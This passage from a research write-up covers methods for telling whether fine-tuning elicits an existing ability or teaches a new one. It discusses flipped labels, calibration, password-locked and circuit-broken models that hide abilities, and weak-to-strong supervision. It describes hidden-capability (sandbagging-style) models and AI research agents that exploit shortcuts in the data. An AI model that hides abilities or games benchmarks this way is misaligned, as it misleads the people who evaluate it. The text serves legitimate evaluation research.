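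These comparisons concern training methods, but changing the target could cause the same problem. Lee and colleagues found that the best learning rate tends to be lower where the loss curves more sharply. For a single two-way choice, the curvature with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a neutral model and 0.02 for one that gives the target 2%. The second model could take larger steps at first, but it would have to pass through the sharply curved region later. It is uncertain whether this carries over to a full network. Researchers should report results at every learning rate they try, since a slowdown that appears at only one may be due to the choice of rate.

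### Format and answer length

Learning the answer format can hide a slowdown. Suppose a new format adds 15 bits to the loss on each of the first ten examples, whatever the labels. This adds 150 bits to every run, so the flipped and neutral totals become 261 and 168 bits. The difference is still 93 bits, but the ratio falls from about 6 to less than 2.

If the format is new in only one of the runs, it can create an apparent slowdown or reverse a real one. When the loss is calculated over the model's full vocabulary, an arbitrary label such as "foo" might start with a probability of one in a million and a loss of about 20 bits, compared with 5.64 bits for a flipped label. The arbitrary labels would then look harder to learn than the contradictory ones. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the target's probability by the combined probability of the two permitted labels before they calculate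 the loss. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

The average loss per token also depends on how the answer is split into tokens. Suppose the target changes from 072 to 075 and each digit is a token. If the model gives the final 5 a probability of 2% and is certain of the other two digits, the loss is 5.64 bits per answer but 1.88 bits per token. If 075 were a single token with the same 2% probability, both figures would be 5.64 bits. Loss per answer is therefore easier to interpret when comparing arithmetic rules, although loss per token is useful when answers vary in length.

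Accuracy also penalises long answers. If a model gets each digit right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a three-digit answer entirely right only 73% of the time. To reach 90% on whole answers, it needs 96.5% on each digit. The model would reach 90% sooner on one-word labels, even if it learned each token equally fast.

### Choosing a threshold and allowing for noise

The choice of threshold can exaggerate the effect of a prior or nearly erase it, as in the one-parameter calculation. Default labels can also make the ratio of examples needed meaningless, because a model that starts above the threshold needs none. It is safer to report the difference in examples needed at several thresholds, along with the full learning curves.

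Researchers should set the loss thresholds before they see the results. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on all the available data and using its loss as the threshold, which guarantees that the threshold is attainable. With counterfactual targets, researchers should also check that each run can reach the threshold, since a default run may end with a lower loss than any other.

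Frequent testing can also make a model appear to reach a threshold too early. A model with a true accuracy of 85% has about a 10% chance of scoring 90% or more on 100 questions. If researchers test it ten times on fresh questions while its accuracy stays at 85%, it will score 90% or more at least once about two-thirds of the time. Requiring several consecutive scores above the threshold, or using a larger test set, makes this less likely.

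EDL needs no accuracy threshold, but it is sensitive to errors in the final test loss because the formula multiplies that loss by the number of training examples. With 200 examples, an error of 0.05 bits changes EDL by 10 bits, more than half of the neutral run's total. The order of the training examples also adds variation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the uncertainty of each estimate, which requires several shuffles of the data and a test set at least as large as the training set.

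### Comparing with arbitrary labels as well as the default

In the invented case, the gap between default and flipped labels is 111 bits. Comparing both with the neutral run, which uses arbitrary labels, attributes 18 bits to learning a rule without help from familiar labels and 93 to overcoming the old answer. Researchers therefore need a neutral run as well as a default one to estimate how much the contradiction itself slows learning.

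For arithmetic, the equivalent run teaches the new rule with "◇" in place of "+". If a model learns slowly with both symbols, it may lack a computation the rule requires, or it may have trouble working out the rule or using the unfamiliar symbol.

Teaching the skill beforehand can help separate these explanations. Researchers could train one copy of the model on the new rule with "◇" and another on ordinary addition with "◇", then train both on the new rule with "+". The second copy controls for practice with the symbol and the format. If the first copy needs far less information than the second, learning the rule accounted for a large part of the information originally needed. If the two need about the same amount, and the first copy had mastered the rule with "◇", that information went mostly toward unlearning the old meaning of "+".

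## Using contradictory targets to calibrate other tests of elicitation

Researchers have proposed several tests for telling elicitation from teaching, such as counting how many parameters a model has to change to learn a task. They need to try each test on cases where they already know the answer before they trust it on disputed ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) illustrates this need with trials of prompting and probing methods on datasets with realistic difficulties, such as a conspicuous feature unrelated to whether an answer is true. That feature made every method perform worse. Earlier evaluations used idealised datasets, so they may have overstated how well the methods work.

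### The calibration procedure

In a known-positive case, researchers know that the model already has the ability in question, and in a known-negative case they know that it lacks it. A false positive is a result that points to elicitation in a known-negative case. A false negative is a result that points to teaching in a known-positive one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the test on known-positive cases.
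2. Run it on counterfactual targets, and on the same rules with arbitrary labels or unfamiliar symbols.
3. Run it on random labels.
4. Use half of the cases to set the threshold between elicitation and teaching, and count the errors on the other half.
5. Report the rates of false positives and false negatives, then apply the test to the disputed case without moving the threshold.

Suppose a test correctly identifies 18 of 20 known positives but also passes 4 of 20 known negatives. A pass is then 4.5 times as likely when the ability is present as when it is absent. If researchers initially put the probability of elicitation at 50%, a pass raises it to 82% and a fail lowers it to 11%. These rates are uncertain with so few cases. Even if none of the 20 known negatives had passed, the true false positive rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

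Researchers should score the random-label run against the random labels. Wang and colleagues also randomised the labels in some of their prompts, but they scored the answers against the correct labels, which measures how well a model retains its old answers when the labels are noisy.

### Models with a hidden ability

Password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, are convenient for calibrating elicitation tests because researchers hide the ability themselves and so know it is there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing. For programming tasks, they had a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and compared the results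 with the models' performance when given it.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, it took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice example gives the model less information and is easier to memorise. One letter out of four carries at most two bits, while a program has hundreds of tokens. A rule that elicitation takes fewer than 50 examples would therefore have worked for programs but given a false negative on MMLU. For this reason, the known positives used to calibrate such a rule need answers of the same kind as the disputed case.

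Demonstrations from one easily recognised group of problems also unlocked good performance on other groups, and even abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. This transfer is evidence that the model already had these abilities, because examples of one task are unlikely to teach a very different one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that training a model directly on the task to be measured may teach it the task, so developers can choose different training and test tasks to elicit an ability without teaching it.

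Poor demonstrations can produce false negatives, where training fails to fully bring out an ability the model has. In one task, models had to explain what is wrong with a program. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on reference explanations, performance never reached the level seen with the password, probably because the models couldn't imitate those explanations well. Performance came very close to that level when they used explanations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

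An ability that researchers hid by fine-tuning may also be easier to recover than one that pretraining left unused. Greenblatt and colleagues partly answer this concern, since they found broadly similar results in models trained from scratch with the lock. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the internal activations behind chosen outputs, to make the ability harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both ordinary locked models and circuit-broken ones, while activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, did not. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Researchers who calibrated a prompting test only on multiple-choice questions would therefore have trusted it and missed the hidden programming ability.

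### Which counterfactual targets are known negatives

The main objection to calibrating with counterfactual targets is that they reuse old abilities, such as classifying reviews or adding, so they aren't clean known negatives. If researchers treated all these targets as known negatives, a sound test would seem to produce false positives whenever it detected the reused ability. The researchers would then adjust the threshold until the test detected contradiction instead.

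Researchers can respond by grading each target by what the model must compute and what the training data must supply. Some counterfactual targets can then serve as known positives where the model's prior favors a different answer, which ordinary locked models don't provide. For a known negative, researchers can create a table that assigns a random digit to each of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, and have the model use it to combine numbers column by column, without carrying. The pretraining data can't contain the table because the researchers generate it afterwards. Each entry is one of ten digits and carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so the training data must supply about 332 bits.

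| Target | What training must supply | Place in the calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | One bit: whether the labels are swapped | Known positive with a contrary prior, if the model can already classify the inputs |
| a + b + k, with k from 1 to 8 | Three bits: the value of k | Known positive with a contrary prior, if the model can follow the rule when prompted |
| Base 9 | When to carry, unless the model already knows | Leave out until prompting settles whether the model can do it |
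| Random digit table | About 332 bits | Known negative |
| Random labels | One bit per example with two labels, and no rule | Control for memorisation |

This grading makes prompting part of the calibration, so researchers must decide which prompts are fair. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they exclude prompts that effectively supply the ability. To test French vocabulary, for example, a prompt may tell the model to imitate a translator but may not include a dictionary. Similarly, a prompt may state that "+" now means "add, then add 3 more", because the model must still do the addition. A prompt that includes the random digit table is unfair because it supplies the information the model was supposed to lack.

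It is harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than that it has one, because an untried prompt might reveal the ability. The random table avoids this problem for knowledge, but learning it mostly means memorising 100 entries. For skills, researchers can start with a model that performs poorly under every prompt they try, then teach the skill to one copy and leave another alone. The taught copy is known to have the skill, and the untaught copy is the best available example of a model without it. Donoway and colleagues report that such prior training can change the number of bits per parameter at which small adapters fall behind, and that this change can exceed a factor of ten.

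A task can also be impossible for one method even if it is easy for the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a deliberately impossible test for internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a method that searches for labels a model finds consistent with one another. The researchers preferred every poem that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did no better than guessing. The task is a good known negative for a method that uses no labels, since nothing revealed the preference. It would be unsuitable for a fine-tuning test, because the model can surely recognise the word "sun" and would need only a few labels to learn the preference.

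### Counting the parameters a model needs

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that the number of trained parameters might help distinguish elicitation from teaching. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning, but recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. A logistic curve described the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across task formats, model sizes and model families. The paper's simplified explanation is that each parameter helps encode access to knowledge the model already has.

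A flipped label could pass the half-gap test without the model learning the flip. Suppose that the pretrained model matches 5% of the flipped labels and full fine-tuning raises this to 95%. If a few parameters make the model answer "negative" every time, it matches 50% of a balanced test set and recovers

(50 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 0.5

of the gap. With arbitrary labels, the model starts near 50% and gains nothing by always giving the same answer. Researchers should therefore count only the recovery above 50%, or require 95% of the gap.

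In principle, a flip could pass even this stricter test with one parameter. If s is the log-odds of "positive" for a review, multiplying s by −1 reverses every answer. But a network is unlikely to have a single weight with that effect, and the test uses randomly chosen parameters. No published experiment appears to have measured how many such parameters a flip needs.

If flipped and arbitrary labels needed about the same number of training examples, both should pass the test, and that result would be correct because the model could already classify the reviews. If flipped labels needed ten times as many, the count would partly measure the strength of the old answer. The test would then give false negatives for latent abilities that conflict with a strongly learned response.

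The random digit table would check for false positives. Ten parameters stored with 16 bits each can hold at most 160 bits, too few for the whole table. A hundred could hold up to 1,600 bits, so this limit doesn't rule out teaching with 100 parameters. If 100 random parameters were enough to learn the table, researchers could no longer treat success with 100 as proof of elicitation.

Random labels need different scoring because neither the original nor the fine-tuned model can predict them on new inputs, so there is no performance gap to recover. Researchers can instead count the parameters a model needs to fit the labels it trained on. For example, 100 16-bit parameters are too few to memorise 10,000 random two-way labels.

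Elicitation results can also depend on model size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. A rank-1 adapter with 0.03% as many trainable parameters also worked well, although that is still nearly 10 million parameters. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse at reasoning, even though their validation loss improved. A test based on loss might therefore indicate successful learning when a test based on accuracy does not. The small models may have lacked the reasoning ability, or they may have been unable to imitate a much larger model's solutions.

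### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong experiments measure how far a strong student improves on the weak supervisor whose labels it learned from. The supervisor is usually a small model that researchers have fine-tuned on correct labels. They also train a copy of the strong model on correct labels to estimate its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy).

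It is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published by OpenAI in 2023, reports positive PGR in nearly all settings for models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. On predicting which chatbot answer people preferred, it was usually about 0.1. Adding a confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the size gap between supervisor and student was widest.

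EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiment and found positive PGR on all but four datasets. On those four, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all almost perfect, leaving hardly any gap to recover. More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used Qwen models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with production data, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

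#### Gains that don't come from the prior

A high PGR is not enough to show elicitation, because a student can average out the mistakes in its supervisor's labels even when the task is entirely new to it. Suppose a supervisor gives wrong results for 30% of the digits in the random-table task, and its errors are random. If each digit pair appears dozens of times in training, the correct result will almost always be the most common one. The student could learn the table from these labels, score close to 100% and have a PGR near 1, with no prior knowledge of the table.

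Real supervisors make more systematic mistakes, which are harder to average out, but students can still gain in other ways. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that in a simple linear model, a student can beat its teacher by using a stronger penalty against fitting noise. Wen and colleagues' agents also found shortcuts in the data. The most frequent answer to a maths problem was often correct, so an agent could predict the labels without using the supervisor or any latent ability of the student.

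Theory also supports a role for pretraining. Moniri and Hassani show that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and get the hard ones from its own pretraining. *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) prove in simplified settings that weak supervision can elicit knowledge the strong model already has. These proofs show that elicitation can produce the gain, but researchers still have to find out whether it did in a given experiment.

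Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the best evidence on this from language models. They trained students from 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, with billion-parameter models as supervisors. Students from about the first 15 Pythia checkpoints essentially failed to improve on their supervisor, while students from later checkpoints did improve on it, with gains that eventually levelled off. On one dataset, the accuracy of a linear probe before weak-to-strong training accounted for about 90% of the variation in the Pythia students' performance.

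Yao and colleagues froze each network and trained only a new linear output layer, so training on the supervisor's labels couldn't add features to the network. The advantage of students from later in pretraining must therefore have come from features learned in pretraining. This means early pretraining checkpoints could serve as known negatives for PGR, at least for features that a linear layer can use.

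### How a contrary prior could lower PGR

On a default task, the student's prior helps it resist the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the student gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, or log-odds of 2.20, and the supervisor is right 70% of the time. A single label carries log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the label is wrong, an ideal reasoner would subtract 0.85 from 2.20, leaving log-odds of 1.35 for the correct answer, or a probability of 79%.

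When researchers flip the target, the same prior favors the wrong answer. A student that still relies on its pretrained answers favors the wrong one by 1.35, even when the supervisor's label is correct. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. On a counterfactual target, much of that disagreement may come from the student reverting to its pretrained answers, which lowers accuracy.

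A student can avoid this problem by learning the flip as a general rule. It can then reverse its own judgments, which are more accurate than the supervisor's, and the prior becomes helpful again. But noisy labels make the rule harder to find. The ideal reasoner in the earlier example needed three examples when 5% of labels were wrong, but would need about 20 on average if 30% were wrong.

Training methods will probably differ in how well they work on flipped labels. A confidence loss could strengthen the old answers if it takes effect before the student has learned the flipped ones. One method that Wen and colleagues' agents found, with a PGR of 0.78, combines the weak labels with the base model's preferences and falls back on those preferences where the labels seem unreliable. On flipped labels, it would fall back on the wrong answers. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*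 (2026), methods that make a model's answers more consistent succeed when the prior closely matches the process that generated the data. A flipped target breaks that match.

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, should cope better. It finds a direction in the student's activations that separates true answers from false ones, but not which end is which, and the weak labels decide that. A flip would only reverse the direction. In Yao and colleagues' theory, too, pretraining's usefulness for a task depends on

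ρ = |v · v*|,

where v is the main direction in the pretraining data and v* is the direction that determines the correct answers. Because of the absolute value, opposite directions count as perfectly aligned, and the weak labels choose the sign. By this measure, pretraining can support a flipped task just as well as the default one. Low PGR on flipped labels would then reflect the old link between knowledge and answer words, since the knowledge itself is equally useful for both.

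### Comparing PGR on default and counterfactual tasks

These invented results show what a weak-to-strong comparison might find:

| Version of the task | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 70% | 88% | 95% | 18/25 = 0.72 |
| Counterfactual | 70% | 71% | 94% | 1/24 = 0.04 |

The ceilings are almost equal, so the strong model can learn either version from correct labels. If the inputs and the supervisor's mistakes were also the same, averaging out errors should have helped both students about equally. The difference would then suggest that the default student's corrections came mostly from its prior. The strong model could still have the ability for the counterfactual task, because the student may have failed only to find the flip or to give up its old answers. Weak labels also failed to fully bring out an existing ability in Greenblatt and colleagues'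 locked models. When trained on answers from the weaker Llama 7B, these models outperformed it but often remained far below their own performance with the password.

A run with arbitrary labels would help explain the low figure. If its PGR is also about 0.7, the contradiction probably caused the low figure. If its PGR is near zero, the default student probably relied on the familiar meanings of the label words.

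The supervisor's mistakes need to be matched across the default and counterfactual tasks, since *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that students improve more on their supervisors when the errors are hard to imitate. A weak model trained on a counterfactual task may revert to default answers, which are especially easy for the student to imitate because they match its own prior. Researchers can avoid this by training the supervisor on the default task and then flipping all its labels, or adding 3 to all its sums, so that both students receive the same mistakes on the same inputs.

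The test sets also need to be large. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 71% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is 0.06 in PGR if the supervisor's score and the ceiling are 24 points apart. A PGR of 0.04 would then be indistinguishable from zero, even without counting the uncertainty in the supervisor's score and the ceiling.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared PGR on a default task with PGR on its counterfactual version. The closest studies change the data but not the meaning of the target. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that PGR is usually lower when the student trains on a different kind of example than the supervisor did. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses supervisors that learned misleading associations. Both studies give reason to keep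 the inputs identical in the two versions.

### From patterns of results to a verdict

Researchers should base a verdict on several measurements, of which prompting the original model is usually the most informative. The prompts should state the rule without supplying its content, and researchers should sample many answers to each, since Li and Liu warn that rare behaviours are especially easy to mistake for new abilities. Reversion shows that an old answer survived, so it doesn't distinguish elicitation from teaching in any row of the table. "Fast" and "slow" refer to the threshold set during calibration.

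| Speed of learning | Transfer after training | Original model, given the rule | Reversion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | New inputs and new formats | Succeeds | Little | Elicitation |
| Slow, but fast with arbitrary labels or symbols | New inputs and new formats | Succeeds | Some | Elicitation delayed by a contrary prior |
| Slow | New inputs and new formats | Succeeds on a few of many attempts | Little or some | Elicitation of a rare behaviour |
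| Fast or slow | New inputs in the trained format only | Succeeds | Common in other formats | Elicitation, with the new rule applied too narrowly |
| Fast | New inputs and new formats | Fails | Little | Undecided: compare with locked models and the random digit table |
| Slow, even with arbitrary labels or symbols | New inputs | Fails | Little or some | Probably teaching |
| Slow | None | Fails | Little or some | Memorisation, with no sign of a general ability |
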